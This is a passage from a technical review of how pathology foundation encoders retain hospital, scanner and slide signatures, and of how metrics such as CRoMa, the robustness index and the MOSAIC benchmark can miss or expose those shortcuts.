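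Scalbert, Vakalopoulou and Couzinié-Devy (2023), in *Towards Domain-Invariant Self-Supervised Learning with Batch Styles Standardization*, make the same argument for contrastive methods and the DINO family, that spreading out the images in a mixed-style batch can group them by style. They tested it on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tiles from five hospitals. They pretrained small networks on tiles from three of the hospitals, trained a linear probe to recognise tumour using labels from the same three, and measured its accuracy at a hospital used in neither step.

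With SimCLR, a contrastive method, the probe scored 65.1% under ordinary random recolouring. It scored 93.4% when the team gave each tile the style (the coarse colour and brightness pattern) of another tile chosen at random, and 95.0% when they gave the whole batch the style of a single tile, so that style hardly distinguished any two tiles. In MSN, a method that spreads tiles with the same Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure as DINOv2, giving the whole batch one style raised accuracy from 88.8% to 92.0%. For SimCLR, the share of a tile's nearest neighbours that came from its own hospital fell slightly when each tile got its own random style and much further when the whole batch had one style.

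The networks were far smaller than current encoders, so the percentages won't apply to those models. But the experiment directly varied the proposed cause, which is how useful style is for telling tiles apart, and the embeddings depended less on the hospital as style became less useful.

Everyday images give a similar result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unsupervised Domain Generalization*, argue that a contrastive method trained on paintings, photographs and sketches will use the medium as well as the subject to tell images apart. Their remedy, DARLING, compares each image mainly with others in the same medium. On three media absent from training, it averaged 46.2% accuracy, against 39.0% for MoCo V2, a standard contrastive method. But MoCo V2 also improved, from an average of 46.8% to 50.0%, when they widened the unlabelled training images from 40 to 100 object categories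 in the same three media. So a larger corpus can raise a network's accuracy on unfamiliar images while training still rewards it for recording the medium.

### Why more sites could strengthen the incentive

Given the training objective, adding hospitals to the corpus could strengthen their signatures rather than remove them, because the site of a tile carries more information when there are more sites. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a corpus comes in equal parts from two sites, knowing a tile's site gives 1 bit. With a hundred equal sites, it gives log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

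Picking out one tile from a batch of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information. If the batch comes equally from two sites, knowing the site narrows the candidates to 512. If it comes equally from a hundred sites, knowing the site narrows them to about ten and provides about two thirds of the 10 bits.

These figures are upper limits. If one hospital supplies 90% of the tiles and 99 others share the rest equally, knowing the site gives only about 1.1 bits of information, barely more than the 1 bit for two equal hospitals. Tiles from hospitals that use the same scanner and stains also look alike. If a hundred hospitals fall into twenty recognisable groups of equal size, recognising the group gives 4.3 bits.

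This argument is inferred from the training objective, not measured. A direct test would train the same architecture on tiles from two hospitals and on the same number of tiles from a hundred hospitals, then probe both networks for site information. No study in this section did this, but several provide evidence on parts of the argument.

The closest experiment is in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020), which added channels of random bits to images of handwritten digits. The augmentations changed the picture but not the bits, so two views of an image always shared them, much as two crops of a tile share a scanner. Adding only a few bits made a linear probe on the embeddings much worse at identifying the digits. The same happened with larger image collections and with several contrastive losses. Larger batches helped little, because compensating for each added bit requires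 multiplying the batch size.

In another experiment, the team put two digits on one canvas and enlarged one of them from 20 to 80 pixels. At one setting of the method, the probe's accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% for an untrained network. With a network trained with labels, accuracy stayed at about 99%.

Unlike random bits, site signatures probably don't stop an encoder from learning tissue features. With enough random bits, a network can tell nearly every image in a batch apart by the bits alone, so further training teaches it little. Thousands of tiles share a site, so the network still needs tissue features to tell those tiles apart, and the encoder probably records both site and tissue. The random-bit experiments also mostly used methods with explicit negatives, which DINOv2 lacks, although a short trial with BYOL, which also has no negatives, ran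 into the same problem.

There is also a theoretical objection. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, for any image feature, an encoder that records the feature and one that ignores it can both reach the minimum of an idealised version of a standard contrastive loss. An encoder that ignores the site could therefore also be optimal, and which one training produces depends on factors the objective does not determine, such as the augmentations and the network. A longer embedding does not guarantee that site information is kept, because *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) proves that contrastive training can settle on solutions that discard much of the input even when the embedding has plenty of room.

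Results from outside pathology fit the idea that variety alone does not solve the problem. *Adapting Self-Supervised Representations to Multi-Domain Setups* (Kalibhat, Sharpe and colleagues, 2023) found that self-supervised models generalise poorly to unseen kinds of image even after training on a mixture of kinds. *Metadata-guided Consistency Learning for High Content Images* (Haslum, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2023) found that self-supervised methods underperform on microscope images from drug screening, and lists technical differences between batches as one difficulty. Neither result shows whether a hundred sources are worse than two.

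### Site prediction from nine encoders

In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether pathology encoders had lost site information. Batch effects are technical differences between groups of samples. The team chose nine public encoders that differed as much as possible. The smallest, Ciga, had 11 million parameters and was trained on 400,000 tiles. Prov-GigaPath had the most parameters, at 1.1 billion, and Virchow had the largest training corpus, at 1.5 million slides. The others were HIPT, RetCCL, CTransPath, Phikon, UNI and an encoder the team called Kang-DINO.

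The test images came from two collections. One held 210 slides of squamous-cell lung cancer from five TCGA sites, with at most one slide per patient. The other was CAMELYON16, with about 400 lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at two Dutch hospitals, in Nijmegen and Utrecht. Within each collection, all slides show the same organ and disease, which limits how much patient differences could reveal the site but doesn't rule it out. For example, 11 of Indivumed's 38 lung slides showed stage IIIB tumours, compared with none of Asterand's 50.

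The team drew about 50,000 tiles from each site and kept all of a patient's tiles in the same training, validation or test set. They then trained three classifiers to predict the site from a tile's embedding: a linear probe, a k-NN probe with k = 5, and a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns a tile to the site whose average embedding is closest.

The linear probe identified the hospital almost perfectly on CAMELYON16, where guessing gives 50%. On the lung slides, where guessing gives 20%, it exceeded 90% for most encoders. The two distance-based classifiers exceeded 90% on CAMELYON16 and 75% on the lung slides for most encoders.

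The team then normalised the stain colours of all tiles with the widely used Reinhard and Macenko methods. Site accuracy fell for every encoder, but for most encoders the linear probe still scored above 80% on the lung slides and above 97% on CAMELYON16. The distance-based classifiers lost more accuracy than the linear probe. Normalisation seems to remove the part of the site signature that shifts embeddings most, but leave subtler traces that a linear probe can still detect.

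Kömen and colleagues also report that newer encoders, which perform better on diagnostic tasks, generally showed stronger site signatures. They interpret this as a possible trade-off between performance and susceptibility to batch effects, but that interpretation goes further than the evidence. On CAMELYON16, site-prediction accuracy was close to 100% for nearly every encoder, so there was little room for a trend to appear. Newer encoders also tend to have longer embeddings, and a linear probe usually recovers more information of any kind from a longer embedding. The distance-based classifiers recovered less site information from Virchow, which had by far the largest corpus, than from UNI, Prov-GigaPath or Phikon.

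De Jong and colleagues found a similar pattern with linear probes, which predicted site less accurately from Virchow (0.932) and Prov-GigaPath (0.934) than from the much smaller Phikon (0.987). Together, the two studies give good evidence that scale had not removed site information, and little reason to think that scale had strengthened it.

### Tumour labels that follow the site

Kömen and colleagues also tested whether a diagnostic model would use the signature, by building training sets in which the hospital increasingly predicted the diagnosis. They took 2,500 tiles from each of 28 CAMELYON16 slides, seven with tumour and seven without from each hospital. Every training set had 15,000 tumour tiles and 15,000 normal ones, and the sets differed only in which hospitals the tiles came from.

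| Set | Nijmegen, tumour | Nijmegen, normal | Utrecht, tumour | Utrecht, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, balanced | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Training, mild link | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Training, strong link | 12,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Training, complete link | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Test | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

In the four training sets, Cramér's V between hospital and label is 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The test set reverses this association, so a linear probe that had learned only to recognise the hospital would misclassify every test tile.

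After balanced training, probes on the encoders' embeddings recognised tumour with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy dropped clearly with the strong link, and with the complete link it fell below chance (50%), to around 20% for some encoders. Stain normalisation helped most when the link was strong or complete, but the probes remained far below their scores after balanced training, and were still below chance with the complete link.

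Virchow and UNI held up slightly better than older encoders such as Ciga, especially with the mild and strong links, although the site was at least as easy to read from their embeddings. Kömen and colleagues do not explain this and call for further work. One plausible explanation is that the probe relies less on the hospital when tissue already predicts the labels well. With the mild link, the hospital alone predicts the label for two thirds of the training tiles. If tissue in the same embeddings predicts more than 90%, the hospital adds little. Newer encoders separate tumour from normal tissue more clearly, so their probes would rely on the site less even though it remains just as readable. With the complete link, hospital and tissue both fit the training labels perfectly, and the probe will use whichever is easier to pick up. The results for that link suggest that this was usually the hospital.

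The advantage of Virchow and UNI may also be partly due to chance, because the 10,000 test tiles came from only four slides, at 2,500 tiles per slide. The team repeated the training five times, but always on the same slides, so the spread they report does not show how much the results depend on which slides were used. The collapse under the complete link is too large for the choice of slides to explain.

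### Where the signature sits in the embedding

Three further experiments examined how four of the encoders (CTransPath, Phikon, UNI and Virchow) store site information. The first measured the distance from one CAMELYON16 tumour tile to 1,000 tiles from the same slide, 5,000 from five other slides from the same hospital, and 5,000 from five slides from the other hospital. Half of the tiles in each group showed tumour.

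Within the same slide, tumour tiles lay closer to the starting tile than normal tiles did, as they should. Across slides, the distances for the two kinds largely overlapped, and tumour tiles from the other hospital lay about as far away as normal tiles from the same hospital. A search for similar tissue from this tile would therefore return normal tissue from its own hospital as readily as tumour from elsewhere. The experiment used a single starting tile, and the 2026 robustness index and CRoMa later measured the same problem over whole datasets.

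For the other two experiments, the team used principal component analysis, which ranks directions in the embeddings by how much the data vary along them. With only the first ten directions, a k-NN probe on UNI or Phikon predicted the lung site almost as well as with the full embedding. CTransPath and Virchow needed 20 to 30 directions. Individually, many of the highest-ranked directions separated the sites well, but so did some lower-ranked ones.

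Because the site signature is prominent, a diagnostic model is likely to encounter it early in training. The signature is also spread over many directions, so dropping one or two of them cannot delete it.

### Errors traced to tiles from the same site

At about the same time, De Jong and colleagues asked whether the site contributes to mistakes. They chose five cancer types (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five TCGA sites. Twenty of the 25 combinations had slides, and the team took ten slides from each and ten tiles from each slide, for a total of 2,000 tiles. They tested ten pathology encoders in several versions, along with SRA_MoCo_v3, a small model designed for robustness.

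Linear probes identified site from the pathology encoders with accuracies from about 0.93 to 0.993, the highest for Phikon-v2. UNI2-h was more accurate than UNI by 0.041 on cancer type and 0.004 on site. Only SRA_MoCo_v3 had low site accuracy, at 0.692. It also had the lowest cancer-type accuracy, 0.486, so its low site accuracy came with a poor representation of tissue.

To trace errors, the team took tiles that a k-NN classifier had assigned to the wrong cancer type and counted how many of the neighbours that voted for the wrong type came from the tile's own site. They limited this to breast and colon, which all five sites had supplied, so the share would be one in five for an encoder unaffected by site. Every encoder's share was higher. For example, a breast tile from Asterand that the classifier called colon tended to have colon tiles from Asterand around it.

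A linear probe might avoid this problem, since it can ignore the parts of the embedding that record the site. De Jong and colleagues tested this by running the k-NN classifier with many values of k and counting, for each tile, how often neighbours from the same site caused a misclassification. Tiles with high counts were also more often wrong under logistic regression, which they take as a sign that the site influences linear probes too. The result is suggestive, but difficult tiles could also produce it. A tile of plain connective tissue has little to identify its organ, so its nearest neighbours will match it mainly by stain, and a linear probe will fail on it whether or not the probe uses site information.

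The team also noticed that encoders with high accuracy on cancer type had high accuracy on site, and they ask whether one depends on the other. The dataset's design is evidence against a simple dependence, because all twenty combinations of site and cancer type are the same size. The best guess at cancer type from site alone would be right for a quarter of the tiles, the same as always answering "breast".

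Another possible explanation is that the encoders recognise individual slides. De Jong and colleagues do not state whether they kept the ten tiles from each slide together in cross-validation. If they did not, an encoder that recognises a slide would match a tile to others from the same slide in the training set and get both the cancer type and the site right. Their k-NN results would be the most vulnerable to this. Kömen and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting their tiles by patient, and still found site information in every encoder.

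### Small samples and familiar slides

Both studies used small samples. De Jong and colleagues used 200 slides, and Kömen and colleagues used 210 lung slides and slides from two Dutch hospitals whose stains differ visibly. Kömen and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are known for strong batch effects and that they did not test subtler ones. They also did not separate technical causes from unknown biological differences between the hospitals' patients.

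TCGA poses a further problem because several of the encoders trained on it. All of Phikon's training slides came from TCGA, as did all or most of those for HIPT, RetCCL and CTransPath. An encoder may capture more detail from slides it trained on than from new ones, including details of where they came from. This could explain part of Phikon's very high site accuracy, but not Virchow's 0.932, since Virchow trained on slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, although that hospital is one of the five sites. It also does not affect the CAMELYON16 results, which do not come from TCGA.

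Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, avoided most of these weaknesses. They scanned slides from two clinical trials in bowel cancer on five scanners in Oslo. They trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from the embeddings of one trial (about 1,100 patients) and tested it on the other (more than 2,800). Guessing would have given an accuracy of 0.20. The lowest accuracies were 0.986, for Hibou-L, and 0.992, for Prov-GigaPath. Virchow2 and both versions of UNI and H-optimus exceeded 0.998, and Phikon-v2 reached 1.000.

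Patient mix cannot explain this, because the same slides went through the different scanners. The classifier also worked on patients from another trial, so it had not memorised particular slides. The result covers only scanner differences, not the other differences between hospitals. The accuracies are too close to 1 to reveal a modest weakening of the scanner signal between, say, UNI and UNI2-h. But they show that encoders trained on up to 3.1 million slides still record which scanner produced an image.

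Some researchers do not see retained site information as a fault. Henriksen and colleagues cite an argument that encoders should preserve as much information as possible and leave the filtering to the diagnostic model, because a detail that is irrelevant to one task may matter to another. De Jong and colleagues consider a similar defence, that self-supervised training is meant to capture differences between images and that differences between hospitals are real. They doubt that anyone could remove site information afterwards without bias. Hospitals treat different patients, so the parts of an embedding that encode the hospital probably overlap with the parts that encode disease, and removing one would also remove some of the other.

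## The case that scaling makes the remaining shortcuts harder to detect

Linear probes identify the site from encoders of every size, so no large encoder has lost its site signature. Some findings suggest that larger encoders may also keep the signature in a form that the usual measurements miss, which would lead users to trust these encoders too much. Several studies support the claim that common tests miss site signatures, but there is much less support for the claim that they miss more in larger encoders.

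### Site information in the small directions of an embedding

Shrinking a site signature can hide it from distance-based scores without removing any of it. Suppose one direction in an embedding separates two hospitals and another separates tumour from normal tissue, both by 1 unit. Along the hospital direction, each hospital's tiles scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ignoring this scatter, a tumour tile is as far from a tumour tile at the other hospital as from a normal tile at its own, so CRoMa, calculated with ordinary distances for simplicity, is 0.

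Shrinking everything along the hospital direction tenfold puts the hospitals 0.1 apart with a scatter of 0.01, and raises CRoMa to (1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 + 0.1) = 0.82. A linear probe is just as accurate as before, because its threshold, halfway between the hospitals, is still five standard deviations from each centre, so it misplaces fewer than one tile in a million. A k-NN probe would do much worse than before if tiles vary by more than 0.1 in other directions, because each tile's nearest neighbours would then come from both hospitals.

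The effect is milder in real encoders. In the 2024 comparison by Kömen and colleagues, distance-based probes recovered less site information from Virchow than from UNI or Phikon, and Virchow spread that information over more directions. A linear probe could still recover it. But CTransPath, which has 28 million parameters to Virchow's 631 million, spread the information about as widely, so the experiment does not link the spread to scale.

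*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* shows how much developers can change distance-based scores when they try to. The team retrained ten finished encoders to respond less to scanner and stain, which raised the average RI from 0.72 to 0.87. For Phikon-v2, they also grouped lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals by their embeddings and compared the groups with the hospital and tumour labels, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. After retraining, the groups' agreement with hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and their agreement with tumour status rose from 0.00 to 0.67.

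The paper interprets this as the removal of directions that carry scanner and stain information. Its evidence cannot show whether those directions were removed or only shrunk, because the RI, the grouping and a test of matching tiles across scanners all depend on distance, and the main results include no linear probe for site. Fine-tuning also differs from scaling, so the result shows only that an encoder can improve greatly on distance-based scores while its remaining site information goes unmeasured.

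Adding more distance-based scores would not help much. Grisi and colleagues found that, across 20 encoders on Camelyon, ranking by k-NN site accuracy almost exactly reversed the ranking by median CRoMa (rank correlation −0.94) and by RI (−0.95). The scores agree because they all depend on which tiles lie close together.

One good reply is that anyone who runs a linear probe can still find the site with little effort. In the PathoROB study, linear probes on all 20 encoders recovered the hospital of most tiles, according to a figure caption in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*.

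The other reply is that a smaller signature is harder to exploit as well as harder to detect. Training usually penalizes large weights in diagnostic models, and a direction that has shrunk tenfold needs a weight ten times as large to have the same effect. Kömen and colleagues also cite research in which networks relied on features that were easy to pick up over more predictive ones. A diagnostic model would therefore tend to use a large tissue direction before a small hospital direction, unless the labels in its training data closely follow the hospital.

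### Tiles that the average leaves out

An encoder can score well on average and still group a minority of tiles by hospital. CRoMa can reveal this because it scores each tile separately. On Camelyon, 13 of the 20 encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested had a positive median score, meaning that biology outweighed site for the typical tile. The table shows eight of the 20 encoders and, for comparison, the share of tiles that count towards the RI.

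| Encoder | Pretraining slides | Median CRoMa | Tiles at or below zero | Mean of worst tenth | Tiles that enter the RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1M | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 | 31.4% |
| CONCH | 21k | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 | 35.9% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 177k | 0.19 | 9.2% | −0.07 | 38.3% |
| Midnight-12k | 12k | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 | 19.8% |
| H-optimus-1 | over 1M | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 | 17.2% |
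| UNI2-h | over 350k | 0.04 | 37.0% | −0.21 | 13.0% |
| Phikon | 6k | −0.20 | 90.5% | −0.48 | 16.6% |
| Hibou-L | over 1M | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 | 12.1% |

Virchow2 and CONCH share the highest median, 0.20, but site matches or outweighs biology for 12.9% of Virchow2's tiles (about 2,600 of 20,400) and 22.5% of CONCH's. Midnight-12k has a higher median than H-optimus-1 but a far worse bottom tenth. A user who compared only medians would choose the wrong model if the weakest tiles mattered most.

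The mean margin of the worst tenth is negative for every encoder on Camelyon, TCGA 4×4 and Tolkach ESCA, even though medians are generally higher on the last two. The sign alone is weak evidence, because the bottom tenth of any widely spread set of scores can fall below zero. But the size of the failure varies considerably. At a margin of −0.11, different tissue from the same hospital is about 20% closer than the same tissue from the other hospital, and at −0.66 it is about five times as close.

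It is also unclear which tiles make up the bottom tenth. Some may show damaged tissue or little that identifies their class, so the stain could dominate. Grisi and colleagues suggest checking whether low-scoring tiles cluster in particular diseases, hospitals or patient groups, but they have not yet demonstrated this use of CRoMa on any encoder.

The RI has a different blind spot, because it covers only 10% to 46% of the Camelyon tiles, depending on the encoder. The benchmark sets the number of neighbours, k, to the value that best predicts tissue class. On Camelyon that value is 11, because a tile's closest neighbours mostly share both its tissue and its hospital. The first neighbour that shares only one of the two typically appears at about rank 149, so most tiles have none among their 11 neighbours and drop out. A different set drops out for each encoder. On TCGA 4×4, where k is 71, at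 least 99% of tiles enter the index.

The exclusions can also make an encoder look worse than it is. PRISM, which produces one embedding for a whole slide, has an RI of 0.281 on a set of prostate biopsies, which suggests that site clearly dominates, but that figure covers only 10.1% of the biopsies. CRoMa scores all of them and gives a median of 0.26, in favour of biology.

Grisi and colleagues tested whether the RI's main fault was that it ignores distance. They weighted each neighbour by its closeness and left the rest of the index unchanged. On Camelyon, no encoder's score moved by more than 0.07, and the ranking stayed nearly the same. Weighting matters only when a window holds both kinds of informative neighbour, and a median of 4.6% of the tiles that counted had such a window. The fixed window was therefore the main limitation. Even so, the RI and the median CRoMa ranked the 20 encoders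 almost identically (rank correlation 0.95), so the missing tiles rarely change which encoder looks better.

Neither blind spot grows consistently with scale. The share of Camelyon tiles that enter the RI rises from UNI to UNI2-h and from Virchow to Virchow2 (26.4% to 31.4%), but falls from H-optimus-0 to H-optimus-1 (23.7% to 17.2%). Comparing the worst tenths of successive versions is a more direct test, because if scaling conceals site signatures, the median should improve while the worst tenth gets worse.

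| Pair | Worst tenth, Camelyon | Worst tenth, TCGA 4×4 | Worst tenth, Tolkach ESCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow → Virchow2 | −0.18 → −0.11 | −0.18 → −0.17 | −0.05 → −0.04 |
| UNI → UNI2-h | −0.22 → −0.21 | −0.12 → −0.12 | −0.08 → −0.06 |
| H-optimus-0 → H-optimus-1 | −0.15 → −0.14 | −0.11 → −0.10 | −0.08 → −0.04 |
| Phikon → Phikon-v2 | −0.48 → −0.50 | −0.20 → −0.19 | −0.19 → −0.17 |
| Hibou-B → Hibou-L | −0.36 → −0.66 | −0.18 → −0.25 | −0.17 → −0.29 |

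In the three families whose RI improved, the worst tenth of tiles improved in eight of nine comparisons and stayed the same in the other. The results still support a weaker version of the claim, because the median rose by more than the worst tenth did in six of the nine. In those cases, the median overstates how much the weakest tiles improved. From UNI to UNI2-h on Camelyon, for example, the median rose by 0.07 and the worst tenth by 0.01. These differences are small, however, and the published scores have only two decimals.

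Hibou-L has a much worse tail than Hibou-B, but its median and k-NN site accuracy on Camelyon are also worse, so the problem shows up in every measure. Phikon also has a severe tail there, as does Prost40M, a 22-million-parameter encoder trained on about 2,000 slides. Old and small encoders mostly fail more often than the newest ones, and their failures are easy to see.

### Encoders for whole slides

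Many diagnostic questions concern a whole slide, and a slide-level encoder combines thousands of tile embeddings into one. Every tile on a slide shares the same stain and scanner, so averaging the embeddings is more likely to cancel the differences between tiles than to cancel the site signature.

Grisi and colleagues tested four slide-level encoders on PCaBiop, a set of 1,000 prostate biopsies that they balanced between cancer and benign tissue and between two centres, Radboud and Karolinska. For every encoder, a k-NN probe identified the centre with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.987. Accuracy for cancer ranged from 0.716 for Prov-GigaPath's slide encoder to 0.971 for MOOZY, an encoder trained on public collections.

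The median CRoMa was 0.26 for PRISM, −0.02 for MOOZY, −0.30 for TITAN and −0.41 for Prov-GigaPath. Ordinary accuracy can mislead. MOOZY was the most accurate at recognising cancer, yet site matched or outweighed biology for 53.5% of its biopsies, compared with 28.8% for PRISM, which was almost as accurate (0.968).

The team then replaced the cancer label with six grades, from benign to most aggressive, and enlarged the set to 3,000 biopsies. They scored each of the 15 pairs of grades separately to keep the comparison balanced. All four medians were now negative, from −0.09 for MOOZY to −0.47 for Prov-GigaPath. Neighbouring grades look more alike than cancer and benign tissue do, so a fixed site signature would be larger relative to the differences between them. The two sets also differ in which biopsies they contain and how the team scored them, so the finer labels may not be the only cause.

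TITAN's result on PCaBiop contrasts with its result on soft-tissue tumours, where *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reported encouraging robustness. The soft-tissue study measured diagnostic performance, whereas PCaBiop measures which biopsies lie close together in the frozen embedding. A diagnostic model can perform well on an embedding dominated by site differences if it learns from its training data to ignore them.

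Four encoders are too few to show a trend with scale. PRISM had the largest corpus, at 587,000 slides, and the best median. TITAN (336,000) and Prov-GigaPath (171,000) followed in that order on both measures, but MOOZY had the second-best median after learning from about 77,000 sets of slide features. MOOZY's corpus included PANDA, the public collection that supplied the biopsies for PCaBiop.

### Tests that stay inside one institution

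If every tile in a test comes from the same hospital, they all carry the same signature, so it cannot favour one answer over another. The test then measures how well an encoder recognises tissue, but not how well it does so when the hospital changes. MOSAIC, the benchmark from *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, measures the difference directly.

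Each item in MOSAIC has three tiles: a reference, a match of the same tissue class and a distractor of another class. An encoder is correct if the match's embedding is closer to the reference's than the distractor's is, so guessing gives 50%. In the easier version, all three tiles come from one institution. In the harder version, the reference and distractor come from one institution and the match comes from another.

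The study also tested multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The models received the three tiles and a written instruction to compare cells and tissue architecture and ignore differences in staining. The table gives percentage accuracy within one institution and then across institutions for lung cancer slides from TCGA, lymph-node slides from CAMELYON16 and the BEETLE breast cancer collection. ResNet-50 and DINOv2 were trained on everyday photographs.

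| Model | TCGA, lung | CAMELYON16 | BEETLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.8 → 43.5 | 62.5 → 49.2 | 78.6 → 46.3 |
| DINOv2 | 63.2 → 44.3 | 63.3 → 51.5 | 78.7 → 51.0 |
| CONCH v1.5 | 63.2 → 36.5 | 75.8 → 56.5 | 85.9 → 46.6 |
| Midnight-12k | 69.0 → 35.7 | 82.8 → 64.0 | 91.0 → 47.7 |
| UNI2-h | 65.5 → 31.2 | 76.3 → 61.3 | 89.3 → 55.7 |
| H-optimus-0 | 68.3 → 17.7 | 75.8 → 39.8 | 88.8 → 44.7 |
| Virchow2 | 68.3 → 44.0 | 85.3 → 62.5 | 90.5 → 56.5 |
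| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 69.7 → 55.8 | 81.5 → 73.0 | 83.8 → 57.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 70.2 → 58.9 | 79.7 → 68.1 | 86.3 → 57.1 |

On the TCGA slides, the five pathology encoders were 63% to 69% accurate within an institution and 18% to 44% accurate across institutions. An accuracy below 50% means that the encoder usually matched a tile to one from the same hospital over one of the same tissue class. The most extreme case was H-optimus-0 with tumour tiles from the Mayo Clinic. It chose the correct match in 82 of 100 trials when the match also came from Mayo, but when the match came from another site, it chose the normal tile from Mayo in 96 of 100.

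These results look much worse than the CRoMa scores. H-optimus-0 has a slightly positive median CRoMa (0.05) on both Camelyon and TCGA 4×4. The results probably differ because CRoMa compares the five nearest tiles of each kind, whereas MOSAIC draws the match and the distractor at random. Two random tumour tiles can look quite different, which makes a shared stain more likely to decide the comparison. CRoMa is more relevant to a search that returns the closest few cases, and MOSAIC is more relevant to sorting a whole collection into groups.

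The lung results also have a low ceiling, since most models scored close to 50% on normal tiles from two of the three TCGA sites even when all three tiles came from the same institution. The label "normal" probably covers any tissue outside the annotated tumour, so a normal match can show a different kind of tissue from the reference. The samples are small as well, with 600 cross-institution items from 30 slides on TCGA and 400 from 40 slides on CAMELYON16.

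On TCGA, all six language models scored higher across institutions than every pathology encoder. On CAMELYON16, the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 73.0%, compared with 64.0% for Midnight-12k. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, although the team picked both models after seeing the scores. On BEETLE, the lead over Virchow2 was only 1.4 points. The prompt told the language models to ignore staining, which explains part of their advantage. When the prompt asked only which candidate was more similar, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 70.5% to 66.8% on CAMELYON16, still above every pathology encoder, and GPT-5 Nano fell from 59.0% to 55.5%, below most of them.

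Three language models scored higher across institutions on TCGA than their own image encoders did when judged by distance alone. Qwen3.5 scored 58.9% and its encoder 41.0%, Gemma 3 scored 52.7% and its encoder 38.5%, and GLM-4.6V scored 47.3% and its encoder 40.3%. The embeddings therefore probably contained tissue information that distance did not reveal but the rest of the model could use. Measuring similarity by distance may likewise explain part of the pathology encoders' failure.

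The paper concludes that more training data does not solve the problem and suggests that the training objective is the likely cause. The five pathology encoders it tested show no clear trend with the amount of training data. Virchow2, trained on by far the most slides, did best across institutions on TCGA and BEETLE, while H-optimus-0, trained on 500,000 slides, did worst on all three collections. But the encoders also differ in many other ways, so a comparison of five cannot show that scale has no effect.

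Concealment can be measured by the drop from the within-institution score to the cross-institution score. On TCGA, the drop was 33 points for Midnight-12k, 34 for UNI2-h, 51 for H-optimus-0 and 24 for Virchow2, in order of increasing corpus size. Among these pathology encoders, the drop did not grow steadily with corpus size on TCGA or on the other two collections. The two encoders trained on photographs had smaller drops than every pathology encoder on all three collections. On TCGA, pathology training raised the within-institution score by up to six points but did not raise the cross-institution score, so the gain overstated how well the encoders performed across institutions.

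### Benchmarks that share slides with the pretraining corpus

An encoder can score misleadingly well on a benchmark if its pretraining data included the benchmark's slides, and larger corpora make this harder to rule out. The clearest case is Midnight-12k, a 1.1-billion-parameter model pretrained only on 12,000 TCGA slides. In tests by Grisi and colleagues, it ranked seventh by median CRoMa on Camelyon, with 0.11, but first on TCGA 4×4, with 0.40 against 0.16 for the runner-up, GenBio-PathFM.

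The team checked how much of this lead came from overlap by comparing each encoder's margins on two groups of tiles in a larger version of the oesophageal dataset, 2,500 from TCGA and 13,800 from elsewhere. Midnight-12k's median margin was 0.82 on the TCGA tiles and 0.60 on the others. This means the different tissue was about 10 times as far away as the matching tissue on the TCGA tiles, and 4 times as far on the others.

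Every other encoder also gained on the TCGA tiles, including the one that learned from photographs (1.21-fold), so those tiles were easier. The median gain was 1.36-fold for the nine encoders with TCGA in their corpora and 1.26-fold for the rest. Phikon, which like Midnight-12k learned only from TCGA, gained 1.35-fold. Midnight-12k still ranked first on the tiles from elsewhere, so overlap probably enlarged its advantage but did not create it.

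On MOSAIC's TCGA lung slides, however, Midnight-12k scored 35.7% across institutions, below Virchow2 and about level with CONCH v1.5. Midnight-12k's lead depends heavily on the choice of test, even within the collection that supplied its training data, so it is a poor guide to how the encoder will behave on a new hospital's slides.

Overlap between the pretraining corpus and the evaluation data does not always help. GPFM is the only one of the 20 encoders whose disclosed corpus includes CAMELYON. Its median CRoMa on Camelyon is −0.10, and 75.3% of tiles score at or below zero.

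Shortcuts are harder to detect in encoders trained on larger corpora because those corpora tend to be private. All seven tile encoders in the study that were trained on 350,000 slides or more used proprietary archives. Outsiders can find out which company or hospital supplied the slides, but they cannot search the archive for a benchmark's slides or for other slides from the same laboratories. Grisi and colleagues note that some corpora are only partly disclosed and that they cannot exclude further overlap. For an encoder trained on a small public corpus, such as Midnight-12k, researchers can identify the overlap and estimate its effect.

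### Signatures that nobody has labelled

All these scores need a label for the source of the unwanted variation, and in nearly every study that label is the hospital. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that CRoMa cannot identify a confounder that nobody specified in advance, and they treat the hospital as the only confounder.

Hospital labels can miss the cause of a site signature. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, three of the five Dutch hospitals used the same scanner model, and their tiles formed a single cluster in Phikon-v2's feature space, while the two hospitals with other scanners each formed their own. The "site signature" in that dataset is thus largely a scanner signature. If one of the three hospitals replaced its scanner halfway through data collection, its slides would probably split into two groups, and a score based only on hospital labels would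 count the change as variation within one site.

Individual slides also carry signatures. Another part of MOSAIC uses eight breast cancer slides from one collection, HER2ST. When all three tiles came from the same slide, the pathology encoders identified the matching tissue in 70% to 74% of trials. When the match came from a different slide, they did so in 44% to 46%, slightly below chance. The RI and CRoMa exclude neighbours from the same slide, so neither score would reflect this kind of failure.

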